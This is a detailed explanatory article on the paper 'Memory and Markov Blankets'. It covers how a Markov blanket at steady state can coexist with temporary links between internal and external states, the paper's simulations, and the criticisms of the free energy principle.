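# "Memory and Markov Blankets" by Parr, Da Costa, Heins, Ramstead and Friston

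## Why did a Markov blanket seem to rule out memory?

*Memory and Markov Blankets*, a theoretical paper by Thomas Parr, Lancelot Da Costa, Conor Heins, Maxwell Ramstead and Karl Friston, appeared in the journal *Entropy* in August 2021. It deals with a difficulty in theoretical biology. Some theorists describe a living thing as a random system with a boundary, and they require that the inside and the outside share no information beyond what the boundary's present state supplies. Memory looks like a counterexample, because a person who remembers something out of sight has information about the world that is no longer available at the eyes, ears or skin.

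"Memory and Markov Blankets" gives the example of a person looking at a surface. Light from the surface falls on the retina, and activity in the brain comes to represent the surface. Then the person closes their eyes. The retina now carries no information about the surface, and if it was the only link between surface and brain, the brain should carry none either. By this reasoning, Parr and colleagues write, "we would forget about everything not currently in our field of view". Everyday experience and neurobiology both contradict this. When a creature has to wait between seeing a stimulus and acting on it, some neurons keep firing at a raised rate after the stimulus has gone, which neuroscientists call delay-period activity.

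The difficulty matters because of the free energy principle, a theory that grew out of Friston's work in neuroscience. According to this principle, one can describe any system with the right kind of boundary as if its internal states inferred the external ones. The theory would be of little use for studying brains if it left no room for memory. Parr and colleagues argue that Markov blankets and memory are compatible, because the independence holds in the distribution that a system reaches in the long run but need not hold before then.

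### The boundary

The theory sorts the variables of a system and its surroundings into three groups. Internal states (μ) are inside the system, external states (η) are outside it, and blanket states (b) form the boundary. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025), a review article, gives an example from vision in which the position of an object is the external state, the light pattern on the retina is the blanket state, and the activity of the visual cortex is the internal state. Muscles are also part of a nervous system's boundary, since the brain acts on the world through them.

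The blanket states are a Markov blanket if they make the other two groups conditionally independent:

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the joint probability of an internal and an external state, given the blanket state b. The equation requires this to equal the product of their separate probabilities given b, as with two independent coin tosses. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) lists an equivalent form that is easier to read: p(η | b, μ) = p(η | b). If you know the blanket state, also knowing the internal state doesn't help you predict the external state.

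Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s for networks of random variables, before they were used in biology. A familiar example is the Markov process, a random process in which the present separates the past from the future. Once we know the present state, knowing the past doesn't help us predict what comes next.

The definition allows μ and η to be correlated, even strongly, when b is unknown. It also relates the inside and the outside at the same moment, and the equation contains no earlier values of any variable.

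### Why the system has to forget

A living thing moves through its possible states, partly in a regular way and partly at random. Parr and colleagues write this as

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x stands for all the internal, blanket and external variables together. The function f gives the average motion from each point, called the flow, and ω is random noise. The noise makes any single path unpredictable, but we can imagine a very large number of copies of the system, all starting from the same state and spreading out over time. How the copies are spread at each moment gives a probability distribution, which changes without randomness according to the Fokker–Planck equation.

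For many systems the cloud eventually stops changing. Each copy keeps moving, but as many copies enter any region as leave it. This unchanging distribution is called the steady-state density, and the cloud returns to it after a disturbance. Parr and colleagues use "forgetting" to mean that the starting point makes no difference once the cloud has settled, since any other starting point would have led to the same cloud.

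The reason for requiring a steady state is that a thing would soon become unrecognisable if every disturbance changed it permanently. Organisms keep their temperature and chemistry within bounds by correcting disturbances, which physiologists call homeostasis, so anyone who examines one at random times will find it in one of a limited set of characteristic states. A steady-state density describes this mathematically.

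The boundary is needed because one could hardly identify a thing without some way of separating it from everything else, a justification that Parr et al. admit is close to a tautology. The idea of a memory also makes no sense without a division into inside and outside, because one part of the world must hold the memory and another part must be what it is about.

Parr and colleagues therefore study systems whose steady-state density has a Markov blanket. This combination seems to rule out memory because, whatever happened to such a system before, it returns in the long run to a condition in which μ and η are independent given b.

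### Three variables at steady state

Their main example gives each group a single variable, so x is a list of three numbers in the order μ, b, η. The steady-state density is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with all three averages at zero, so either the covariance matrix or its inverse, the precision matrix, is enough to specify it. The covariance matrix describes how each pair of variables varies together, ignoring the third. The precision matrix shows which pairs remain linked when the third is held fixed, because in a Gaussian a zero in this matrix means that two variables are independent given all the others. Here the only other variable for μ and η is b, so a Markov blanket amounts to a zero where the row for μ meets the column for η.

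With the standard settings in "Memory and Markov Blankets", the rows of the precision matrix are (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 2). Da Costa and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the memory paper, illustrate the blanket condition with the same matrix. Its inverse, the covariance matrix, has the rows (3, −2, 1), (−2, 4, −2) and (1, −2, 3), each divided by four, and contains no zeros. So the internal and external states each have variance ¾, the blanket state has variance 1, and every pair of states is correlated.

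| Pair | Precision | Covariance | Correlation | Correlation in 512 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ and b | 1 | −½ | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| b and η | 1 | −½ | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| μ and η | 0 | ¼ | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The last column comes from a simulation. Parr and colleagues ran the random equation of motion 512 times from the same starting point and recorded where each run was after 16 units of time. The small differences from the exact values are about what would be expected from a sample of that size.

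The internal and external states therefore have a correlation of exactly ⅓. If an observer learns only that the external state is 1, the best guess for the internal state moves from 0 to ⅓, and the variance around that guess falls from ¾ to ⅔. If the observer then learns b as well, the best guess becomes −b/2, with a variance of ½, whatever the external state is. The external state no longer matters because the part of the covariance between μ and η that runs through the blanket, (−½)(−½)/1 = ¼, equals their total covariance.

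### The data processing inequality

Mutual information, written I, measures how much information the inside of such a system carries about the outside. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Take the information that μ carries about b and η together. One can count it in two orders, starting with b or starting with η:

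I(μ; b, η) = I(μ; b) + I(μ; η | b)

I(μ; b, η) = I(μ; η) + I(μ; b | η)

The term I(μ; η | b) is the conditional mutual information, meaning what μ and η share beyond what b already provides. A Markov blanket makes it zero. Setting the two lines equal then leaves I(μ; b) = I(μ; η) + I(μ; b | η), and since the last term cannot be negative,

I(μ; η) ≤ I(μ; b)

This is the data processing inequality. The internal state μ cannot share more information with the external state η than it shares with the blanket b. The same steps with μ and η exchanged give I(μ; η) ≤ I(b; η), so the internal state also cannot carry more information about the external state than the blanket does.

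Both inequalities are easy to check in the three-variable example, because the mutual information between two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ is −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats. The squared correlation is ⅓ for μ and b, which gives about 0.203 nats, and 1/9 for μ and η, which gives about 0.059. The difference of 0.144 nats is the information μ provides about the blanket when η is already known.

If the eyes are closed and the retina carries no information about the scene, I(b; η) is zero, and the companion inequality forces I(μ; η) to zero as well. Suppose an experimenter shows a light on the left or the right with equal chance, switches it off, and a few seconds later asks which side it was on. A participant who always answers correctly must carry ln 2 (about 0.693) nats of information across the delay. But if neither the blank screen nor the participant's posture gives the answer away during the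 delay, a blanket that holds at that moment allows the participant to carry no information about which side the light was on.

The blanket condition seemed to rule out memory because it excludes any information about the outside that the present boundary lacks, however little. This is stricter than the inequality derived from it, which only limits the total amount of information. That limit could be generous, since a retina has millions of receptors and an open eye in a lit room takes in far more than anyone remembers. But someone standing in a bright kitchen who knows that the scissors are in the closed drawer breaks the condition, even though the total amount of information in their brain may be well under the limit.

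The Markov blanket condition compares what is inside the blanket with what is outside it at a single moment, so it doesn't limit what a brain can retain about a past event that has left no trace in the world. But much of what people remember, such as that the scissors are in the drawer, is useful because it is still true, and the argument does apply to those memories.

### Where the objection came from

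Parr and colleagues call their argument a pre-emptive resolution of an apparent paradox, but Rosas, Mediano and colleagues had published the paradox a year earlier in *Causal blankets* (2020), a paper on how to identify the loop of perception and action that joins an agent to its environment. They divide the blanket into sensory variables, through which the environment affects the agent, and active variables, through which the agent affects the environment. They then apply the data processing inequality to the steady-state distribution and conclude that the Markov blanket formalism "forbids interdependencies induced by past events that are kept in memory" when those events no longer influence the present blanket. Their example is an old memory that is neither caused by any current sensation nor causing any current action. In a footnote, they thank Nathaniel Virgo for noticing the problem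 first.

Rosas and colleagues also objected that the formalism relies on equations of motion in continuous time, which makes it hard to extend to discrete systems, and that it assumes a steady state, which they thought might be too restrictive for some cases of interest. They considered the loss of memory perhaps its most important limitation, and proposed a different kind of boundary, the causal blanket, partly to avoid it. After the memory paper appeared, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl returned to the issue in a commentary, *Embracing sensorimotor history* (2022).

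The worry also appears in Millidge's doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), which is largely sympathetic to the principle. Millidge lists the assumptions on which the principle depends and counts this one as a potentially substantial problem, crediting Martin Biehl and Virgo with raising it. In Millidge's version, a brain's state could hold no more information about the environment than the sense organs and effectors hold at that instant, which would rule out long-term memory and learning.

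Millidge also reports that people working on the principle had tried to get around the problem by separating fast variables from slow ones. Over a short period the slow variables barely move, so they can be treated as fixed while the fast ones settle into a steady state with a blanket. Over a longer period the fast variables change the slow ones, which accumulate a record of what has happened, much as the connections between neurons change more slowly than the neurons' activity. This fits the usual distinction between inference and learning. But the steady state is then only approximate, and the short period must be long enough for the fast variables to settle yet short enough that the slow ones hardly change. Parr and colleagues don't need this separation for their basic result. In their three-variable example, at its standard settings, the noise is equally strong in all three variables,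 and a memory still appears.

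## How can inside and outside stay linked after the sensation has gone?

Parr and colleagues answer that a sensation gives the system a new starting point. The steady-state density and the Markov blanket apply again only after the effects of that starting point have worn off.

### Conditioning on an earlier sensation

Suppose someone hears a phone number and has to keep it in mind after the sound has stopped. The number is the external state, and the sound at the ear is the blanket state at that moment, b₀. Asking what the listener remembers means asking about their brain a little later, given that this sound occurred. In probabilistic terms, we condition on b₀. Parr and colleagues then write

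p(μ, b, η) = lim (τ → ∞) p(μ, b, η, τ | b₀)

where τ is the time since b₀. The left side is the steady-state density, in which μ and η are independent given b. On the right is the density given b₀, which equals the steady-state density only in the limit of infinite time. At any finite τ it is some other distribution, and the definition of the blanket doesn't require μ and η to be independent in it. They may be linked through their common past and not only through the present b.

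Weather forecasts work in a similar way. A city's climate gives a distribution of temperatures for July. Someone who knows today is unusually hot should use a different distribution for tomorrow, but for a day several weeks away, the same climate distribution is again the best guide.

"Memory and Markov Blankets" makes this point in its discussion: "A system cannot *be* at steady-state—it only *has* a steady-state density." The density is a property of the equations of motion, and a single system at a single moment is in some particular state. But the remark goes too far if it means that the steady-state density never describes the present. An observer who knows only that a system has been running for a long time should use that density. Da Costa and colleagues study processes that have this density at every moment, and in two of their simulations they also condition on an improbable b₀ and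 watch the system return. The two descriptions are consistent because only the second conditions on b₀.

A system with a simple steady state can also return to it in a complicated way. Friston, Heins and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets*, warn against confusing the steady state with the return. In one of their examples, the steady-state density is Gaussian, but a distribution that starts from a known state first moves away from the most probable point and then reaches it by a roundabout route.

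The equation shows that the blanket allows memory, but not that any memory forms. In principle, μ and η could remain independent given b throughout a system's return to steady state, so Parr and colleagues need an example in which memory does form.

### Two kinds of flow

The example uses the three variables and the precision matrix Π from the previous section. The equation of motion is

dx/dt = (Q − Γ)Πx + ω

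The vector Πx points in the direction in which probability falls fastest. The matrix Γ is half the covariance of the noise, and the term −ΓΠx is the dissipative flow, which carries the system back towards probable states and offsets the spreading caused by the noise. The term QΠx is the solenoidal flow. Each entry of Q is minus its mirror image across the diagonal, so this flow follows contours of equal probability and, however strong the flow is, leaves the steady-state density unchanged.

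In the example, Γ is diagonal with entries ¼γ, ¼ and ¼γ for μ, b and η. The rows of Q are (0, −θ, 0), (θ, 0, −θ) and (0, θ, 0), so θ sets the strength of the circulation. A third parameter, κ, affects the precision matrix. All three parameters equal 1 at the standard settings.

At the point where all three variables equal 1, for example, Πx is (3, 4, 3). The dissipative flow is then (−0.75, −1, −0.75), which reduces all three variables. The solenoidal flow is much larger, at (−4, 0, 4), and pushes the internal state down and the external state up. According to Da Costa and colleagues, if time ran backwards at steady state, the dissipative part of the motion would look the same on average, but the solenoidal part would reverse. They compare purely solenoidal motion to the orbits of planets, where random fluctuations are negligible.

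### The paper's first simulations

Parr and colleagues start the 512 runs from the previous section at this point, (1, 1, 1). As the runs approach steady state, the averages oscillate around zero. The solenoidal flow causes the oscillations, and the dissipative flow damps them. The published matrices imply that one swing takes about 2.2 time units.

Parr and colleagues then repeat the exercise without random runs. A Gaussian distribution stays Gaussian under these equations, so they only need to calculate how its average and covariance change. The result is what the 512 runs would approach if their number grew without limit. At each moment they invert the covariance matrix to get the precision matrix, and plot its entries. The entry linking μ and η becomes non-zero for a while and then decays back to zero, while the other entries settle at their steady-state values. They call this a transient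 synchronisation, and it is their first demonstration that a system can have a blanket at steady state without having one on the way there.

However, the demonstration doesn't quite match the argument. In these two simulations, all three variables, including the external state, start at known values, whereas the listener knows only the sound. Later simulations in the paper match the argument more closely because they fix only the blanket state, to an almost exact value.

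### Which variables keep a trace of b₀?

When b₀ alone is known, and known exactly, the published parameters give a short formula for the link between μ and η. Parr and colleagues don't state it, and the numbers below are calculations from their parameters, not results they report. With the standard value of κ, the μη entry of the precision matrix at time τ is

g_μ g_η / (1 − gᵀΣg)

Here Σ is the steady-state covariance matrix, and g is a list of three numbers (g_μ, g_b, g_η). It starts at (0, 1, 0) and changes according to

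dg/dτ = Π(Q − Γ)g

The numbers g_μ, g_b and g_η are weights for estimating the earlier blanket state b₀ from the present state of the system. The best estimate is g_μ μ + g_b b + g_η η. At τ = 0 the present blanket state is b₀ itself, so b gets all the weight. Later, μ and η get some weight too, because each has been affected by events around the time of b₀. The denominator is the share of the variance of b₀ that the estimate leaves unexplained.

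So the inside and the outside are linked, given the present blanket, exactly when each adds something to our estimate of the earlier sensation. Both the brain and the world must keep a trace of it.

| Time τ | Weight on μ | Weight on b | Weight on η | Share of variance missed | μη precision entry | Conditional mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
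| 0.25 | −0.56 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.11 | −1.25 | 0.068 |
| 0.5 | −0.95 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.22 | −0.66 | 0.017 |
| 1 | −0.85 | −0.49 | −0.45 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.036 |
| 3 | −0.41 | −0.08 | −0.16 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.0007 |

The conditional mutual information peaks at about 0.068 nats near τ = 0.25, when μ and η have a correlation of 0.36 given b (a negative precision entry means a positive conditional correlation). The link disappears briefly near τ = 0.64, as the weight on η passes through zero, then returns with the opposite sign and a lower peak. The higher peak is slightly more than the 0.059 nats that μ and η share in total at steady state, and about a tenth of the information a participant needs to report whether a light was on the left or the right.

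The value of b₀ does not appear in the formula because, in a Gaussian system, it shifts the averages but not the covariances. A surprising sensation therefore produces exactly as strong a link as an ordinary one. The system starts from the steady-state density with b fixed, so μ and η are independent at τ = 0, and whatever they share later, beyond b, arises from the motion after b₀. The measure therefore leaves out the information b₀ itself carried about the world, which is a large part of what we usually mean by remembering.

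### A direct link between inside and outside

With the standard settings, multiplying out the matrices gives these equations, leaving out the noise:

dμ/dt = −1.5μ − 2.25b − η

db/dt = 1.75μ − 0.5b − 2.25η

dη/dt = μ + 1.75b + 0.5η

The external state η and the internal state μ drive each other directly. Each appears in the other's equation, with coefficients −θ and θ. Although both Q and Π have zeros in the entries that pair μ with η, the solenoidal flow makes μ respond to the slope of the probability density in the b direction, and that slope depends on η.

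In the example of the eye, this would mean that the surface acts on the brain without going through the retina, so closing the eyes wouldn't cut the connection. The simulation still shows that a blanket at steady state is compatible with a temporary link, which is enough for the mathematical claim. It doesn't show that a link can arise when all influence has to pass through the boundary, as in the puzzle.

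Da Costa and colleagues had already pointed out that a blanket at steady state doesn't rule out direct influence. They used the same precision matrix with a different Q, and cited *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* by Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021). Biehl and colleagues noticed that papers on the free energy principle had used two definitions of a Markov blanket. An early version, from 2013, required that neither the inside nor the outside appear in the other's equations of motion. Later versions required the inside and outside to be independent given the blanket in the long-run distribution. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither condition implies the other.

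The proof consists of two examples, each with an internal, an external, a sensory and an active variable. The sensory and active variables form the candidate blanket. In one example, the internal and external variables do not directly influence each other, but the precision entry linking them is −12/85 (about −0.14), so there is no blanket. In the other, they influence each other directly, with a coefficient of about −0.08, but the precision entry is exactly zero, so there is a blanket.

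An even simpler case shows why the first of these can happen. Let η drive b and b drive μ, with nothing flowing back, as in an idealised eye:

dη/dt = −η, db/dt = η − b, dμ/dt = b − μ

With independent noise of equal strength added to each variable, the steady-state correlation between μ and η given b is about −0.04. A blanket state that recently fell to its present value suggests a lower η than one that recently rose to it, and μ retains some evidence of which happened. The system therefore has permanent memory, but it has no Markov blanket, because μ and η remain correlated given b.

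Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, reach the same general conclusion for linear systems with weak coupling. They compare the distinction to one in neuroscience, between the anatomical wiring of two brain regions and the statistical relation between their activities. For systems whose noise is independent across variables, Boege, Drton and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Independence in Stationary Diffusions*, later fully characterised which conditional independences at steady state are guaranteed by the pattern of influences alone. These are only the ones that follow from some variables being independent outright, because they have no common source of influence. If b exchanges influence with both μ and η, every variable eventually affects every other, so the missing link between μ and η does not guarantee a blanket.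 Whether there is one depends on the strengths of the influences.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) accept in their reply, *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, that a missing influence and conditional independence don't imply each other in general, but say that the principle applies only to systems that have both. *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* conjectures that in large, non-linear systems a missing influence nearly always brings conditional independence. It accepts that exceptions predominate in linear systems. The counterexamples of Boege and colleagues are linear, so they don't settle the conjecture.

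The reply to Biehl appeared in *Entropy* on 19 August 2021, six days before the memory paper, and its three authors also co-wrote the memory paper. Under the condition they set in the reply, the free energy principle does not apply to the memory paper's standard example, because the example's external state directly influences its internal state.

### Does the memory survive without the direct link?

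The quickest way to remove the direct link is to set θ to zero and leave γ at 1, so that μ and η affect each other only through b. Once b₀ is known, μ and η still become dependent later, but the dependence peaks at only about 0.0007 nats, near τ = 1.6, roughly a hundredth of the earlier peak. It arises because any change in b after b₀ must come from μ, η or noise, so if μ accounts for more of the change, η probably accounts for less.

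Setting θ to zero removes the circulation as well as the direct link, so this comparison alone can't show that the direct link accounts for nearly all of the difference. To separate the two, one can keep θ = 1 and add a solenoidal term between μ and η, with θ/2 in the μη entry of Q and −θ/2 in the ημ entry. This term exactly cancels the direct influence in both directions and leaves the steady-state density, and therefore the blanket, unchanged.

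| Version of the example | Direct influence between μ and η | Circulation | Peak conditional mutual information (nats) | Time of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | Yes | Yes | 0.068 | 0.25 |
| θ = 0 | No | No | 0.0007 | 1.6 |
| θ = 1 with the added term | No | Yes | 0.10 | 0.36 |

Inside and outside are more strongly linked without the direct influence than with it. The dependence is large in this example because the circulation quickly carries traces of b₀ into both μ and η. So the published illustration doesn't isolate influence through the blanket, but a small change to it does, and the effect Parr and colleagues describe is still there. In the changed version, however, the cancellation works only if the added term has exactly the right size, and a real organism would need some reason for its dynamics to be balanced so precisely.

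## What determines how long the memory lasts?

In the standard example, the link between inside and outside fades within a few units of time. Parr and colleagues simulated the same three variables with different amounts of dissipation, circulation and variance to find out what sets this duration. All the results come from simulations in arbitrary time units, not from brain recordings.

### Four ways to measure it

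One way to measure how long the memory lasts is to see how long the μη entry of the precision matrix stays away from zero. This entry is easy to read off, but its size depends on the units of μ and η, which makes it poor for comparing systems. Also, only in Gaussian distributions does a zero entry mean that μ and η are conditionally independent given the blanket.

Conditional mutual information doesn't depend on units and works for any distribution. But it drops to zero whenever the link changes sign, even though the link soon returns. For weak links it is also roughly proportional to the square of the precision entry, so it seems to fade twice as fast as the entry itself.

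The third measure, information length, is the distance a distribution travels as it returns to steady state. Guel-Cortez and Kim (2020), in *Information Length Analysis of Linear Autonomous Stochastic Processes*, describe it as the number of statistically different states a system passes through. To calculate it, one takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average difference in log probability) between the distributions at the start and end of each short interval, doubles it, takes the square root, and adds up the results. Parr and colleagues then subtract the information length of the blanket alone. The remainder still includes changes unrelated to any link between μ and η, such as the variance of μ returning to normal.

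Unlike conditional mutual information, information length in a Gaussian system also depends on how surprising the sensation was. Guel-Cortez and Kim found that, in a model of a particle on a spring, information length grows roughly in proportion to the distance between the starting average and equilibrium.

Finally, each decay time constant is the time that one component of a disturbance takes to shrink to 1/e (about 37%) of its size. These constants follow from the equations of motion alone, without any choice of starting point. But they don't measure how strong the memory was, and Parr and colleagues note that they don't separate links through the present blanket from links that go beyond it.

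### Changing one parameter at a time

Each simulation starts from the steady-state density, except that the blanket's precision is e⁴ (about 55) instead of 2. This represents an observer who has just measured the blanket state, with a small error, and found it at its expected value. Parr and colleagues vary one of γ, θ and κ from ¼ to 2 while keeping the other two at 1. They say there is nothing special about these limits.

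"Memory and Markov Blankets" presents its results as curves. The numbers below are calculated from its published parameters. The small error in b lowers the standard peak from 0.068 nats, the value given in the previous section, to 0.056 nats.

| Setting | Slowest time constant of the covariances | Length of one swing | Highest conditional mutual information (nats) | Time of that peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
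| Standard | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.056 | 0.27 |
| γ = ¼ | 8.0 | 2.2 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| γ = 2 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.041 | 0.25 |
| θ = ¼ | 2.2 | 9.6 | 0.0012 | 0.67 |
| θ = 2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| κ = ¼ | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.082 | 0.12 |
| κ = 2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.047 | 1.5 |

Greater dissipation (γ) shortens the memory. It strengthens the noise in μ and η as well as the pull that returns them to probable values, so traces of b₀ disappear sooner but the steady state stays the same. The blanket's noise doesn't change.

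The link comes and goes in episodes. Their timing depends mainly on the circulation, which θ controls, and γ has little effect on it. The first episode ends at about τ = 0.62 when γ is ¼ and at about 0.68 when γ is 2. γ does change the relative size of the episodes. At γ = ¼, the second episode is stronger than the first, which reaches only 0.075 nats.

Parr and colleagues interpret the later episodes as a kind of echo, in which a sensation changes the brain, the brain causes an action, and the action synchronizes the brain and the world again. The example only loosely supports this interpretation, because its internal and external states also influence each other directly.

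"Memory and Markov Blankets" also splits the rate of change of the μη precision entry into three parts. The part that contains γ is proportional to the entry itself, so it can weaken or strengthen an existing link but can't start one. A link can only start through the blanket's dissipation or the circulation.

**Circulation (θ).** In the simulations, a larger θ barely changes the time constants, so the memory lasts about as long. The system takes a longer, more winding route back to steady state, but it also travels faster.

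A theorem from *Optimal non-reversible linear drift for the convergence to equilibrium of a diffusion* (Lelièvre, Nier and Pavliotis, 2012) helps to explain this. They studied linear systems with equally strong noise in every variable, which is the case here when γ = 1. They proved that circulation leaves the sum of the decay rates unchanged, and they note that it can't lower the guaranteed rate of return. In the example, the averages of the three variables decay at rates of 0.15, 0.50 and 0.85 without circulation. At θ = 1 the rates are 0.25, 0.63 and 0.63, which also add up to 1.5. The covariances decay at sums of two such rates, so their slowest time constant is 1/(2 × 0.25), or 2.0.

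The best possible circulation would raise the slowest rate to the average of the three rates, 0.5. The circulation in this example can't do that, however strong it is, because it has no effect on a displacement in which μ, b and η are in the proportions 1, −1 and 1. Only the dissipative flow can undo such a displacement. As θ grows, the slowest rate therefore approaches γ/(4κ).

θ does change the strength of the memory. With weak circulation each episode lasts longer, but traces of b₀ reach μ and η slowly, and noise has degraded them by the time they arrive. Parr and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how long a memory lasts and how much information it carries. The trade-off is poor at the bottom of their range of θ, since the peak at θ = ¼ is less than a hundredth of the peak at θ = 2.

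"Memory and Markov Blankets" also cites Guel-Cortez and Kim for a linear relation between circulation and information length. Their linear result concerns the starting position. When they varied the frequency of oscillation, information length first fell and then rose, with a minimum near critical damping, the point at which a disturbed system just stops oscillating. This doesn't conflict with the result for the three-variable example, because changing the frequency of their spring model also changes its steady state, unlike in that example. But the support for a longer path here comes from the memory paper's own simulations.

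**Variance (κ).** The variances of μ and η are each ¾κ, while the variance of b given either one stays at ⅔. If κ is large, μ and η can vary widely at steady state, so the probability density slopes gently, both parts of the flow are weak, and the system returns slowly. If κ is small, the slopes are steep, and the link peaks high and early, then fades fast.

In Bayesian terms, Parr and colleagues compare a narrow steady state to a firm prior belief about how the world should be, because the system responds vigorously when the world deviates from it. When the steady state is wide, deviations last longer, so the inside and outside of the system can stay linked for longer.

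However, κ isn't an independent third influence on memory. If we measure μ and η in units proportional to √κ, the steady state is the same for every κ, and raising κ has the same effect as dividing γ by κ and θ by √κ. Conditional mutual information, information length and the time constants don't depend on the units, so the simulations that vary κ repeat the other two studies in combination. This also casts doubt on the paper's remark that a larger κ increases the damping of the oscillations. Under the published matrices, the oscillations decay at a rate of 1.77 when κ = ¼ and 0.44 when κ = 2.

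### Variables with a few distinct levels

Many things people remember are categories, such as which of several faces they saw. Parr and colleagues therefore built a second model, in which μ, b and η each have three levels. The system jumps at random between the 27 possible combinations of these levels. A master equation, the counterpart of the Fokker–Planck equation, gives the probability of each combination over time.

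At the standard settings, the blanket's three levels have steady-state probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. For each blanket level, one level of μ and one level of η each have a probability of 0.6, and the other levels have a probability of 0.2 each. μ and η are independent given the blanket's level. The simulation starts with the blanket almost certainly at its most likely level.

As in the main result, a temporary link forms across the blanket, and a larger γ makes it end sooner. Changing θ makes little difference. This may be because, at the published standard settings, the circulation changes the rate of any jump by at most a quarter.

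Here κ acts as an inverse temperature, so a larger value makes the steady state sharper, roughly the reverse of its role in the first model. It also affects the blanket. As κ increases, the peak in mutual information becomes higher, narrower and earlier. Some time constants grow with κ and others shrink, because the system leaves a combination at a rate inversely proportional to its steady-state probability. At the standard settings, it stays in the most probable combination for about 1.1 time units on average, and in the least probable for about 0.04.

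Parr and colleagues warn against taking the analogy between the two models too far. One can scale the dissipative and solenoidal parts separately in the continuous model, but doing this in the categorical model can produce negative jump rates and then negative probabilities. With their parameters, θ can be at most 4γ if the rates are to stay non-negative. They don't discuss another difference, which is that the categorical model's dissipative part allows jumps between any two combinations, while the circulation affects only jumps that change all three variables at once. The inside and the outside can therefore change together in a single step, so this model, like the first, doesn't isolate influence through the boundary.

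### Kinds of human memory

The paper's main practical case is the delayed-response task, a standard test of working memory similar to the earlier example of a light on the left or right. Parr and colleagues treat the correct response as the external state, the stimulus and the participant's behaviour as blanket states, and the neural activity that causes the behaviour as the internal state. To answer correctly, the participant needs the internal state to stay linked to the correct response throughout the delay. The next trial has a new correct response, so the old stimulus no longer matters and the blanket holds again.

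*Memory and Markov Blankets* describes this task but does not simulate it. Parr, Rikhye and colleagues simulated a similar task in *Prefrontal Computation as Active Inference* (2019), in which a sound indicates whether a mouse should follow a light or a second sound after a delay. The simulated mouse bridges the delay because, in its model of the task, the rule stays the same during a trial. This mechanism differs from a slow return to steady state.

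The delayed-response task also exposes a problem with how the simulations measure memory. They calculate how much information μ and η still share once the earlier blanket state is fixed. In this task, the stimulus determines the correct response, so fixing the stimulus leaves no uncertainty about the external state. The conditional mutual information is then zero even for a participant with a perfect memory. We can detect the memory only by comparing trials with different stimuli.

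For other kinds of memory, Parr and colleagues offer a sketch:

- Short-term and long-term memory differ in how quickly their physical basis changes. The activity of neurons has time constants of up to hundreds of milliseconds, while the strengths of synapses change over minutes to hours. In the model, a small γ or a large κ gives a longer memory.
- Procedural memory, such as a learned reaching movement, builds up over many repetitions, each of which sets a new starting point. The synaptic strengths that control the sequence of movement gradually come to match the path of the joints.
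- Episodic memory links an event to its time and place. In a maze, the connections between place cells (neurons that fire at particular locations) could retain information about the route.
- Semantic memory links things without a time or place, such as a book's title and its author.

Most of these differ in what the internal, external and blanket states stand for, which the mathematics leaves open. The authors acknowledge that their abstract treatment can therefore contribute little to this level of classification.

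### Limits of the simulations

Parr and colleagues call the simulations simple proofs of principle. The equations for the distributions are linear, which may be a fair approximation near a resting point but is less informative about a system's wider behaviour. Each group has only one variable, so the inside can't have its own rhythms, or fast and slow parts like a brain's activity and connections. For the same reason, the blanket can't have separate sensory and active states, which models of perception and action often need.

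It is also unclear how to estimate the model's parameters for a real system. In the paper's published peer-review record, an anonymous reviewer asked whether one could estimate γ and θ and how one would define κ in practice, and suggested adding a couple of real-world applications. The final article names some candidate quantities, such as firing rates and joint angles, but doesn't fit the model to any data. Without such estimates, a time constant of 2.0 doesn't correspond to any particular length of real time.

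## Does the answer satisfy the critics, and does it fit Bayesian mechanics?

*Memory and Markov Blankets* belongs to Bayesian mechanics, a programme that derives descriptions of inference from the mathematics of random dynamical systems. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) presents the programme as a mechanics for systems that look as if they estimate the causes of their sensations. A "belief" here is only a probability distribution that internal states encode. The programme's results need to hold while a system remembers something, and it is not clear that they do.

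### Reading beliefs from internal states

In a simple version, Da Costa and colleagues pair each blanket state b with an average internal state and an average external state. They then look for a function σ, the synchronisation map, that converts the average internal state into the average external state. It exists if blanket states with the same average internal state always have the same average external state. Otherwise the internal states have too little capacity to represent the differences outside. In the three-variable example, both averages are −b/2, so σ returns its input unchanged.

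The map lets us read every internal state μ as a Gaussian belief about the external state η, centred on σ(μ) and with the variance that η has when b is known. In the example, an internal state of −0.3 encodes the belief that the external state is about −0.3, with a variance of ½. The belief matches the true distribution when μ equals its average for the present b. Otherwise, the two differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of (μ + b/2)², which is one of the terms in the free energy.

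Memory fits awkwardly into this account. Suppose someone looks at the same blank wall on two days, with a different phone number in mind each day. If the blanket state is the same on both days, the average internal state is too, so any difference between the actual internal states must come from deviations from that average. In Bayesian mechanics, such a deviation counts as an error in the belief.

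Da Costa and colleagues simulated what happens after a surprising blanket state. Averaged over many runs, the free energy fell almost steadily. In their three-variable simulation, however, the solenoidal flow first carried the system into regions where its inference was inaccurate, and accuracy returned at steady state. This period of poor inference is also when Parr and colleagues find memory.

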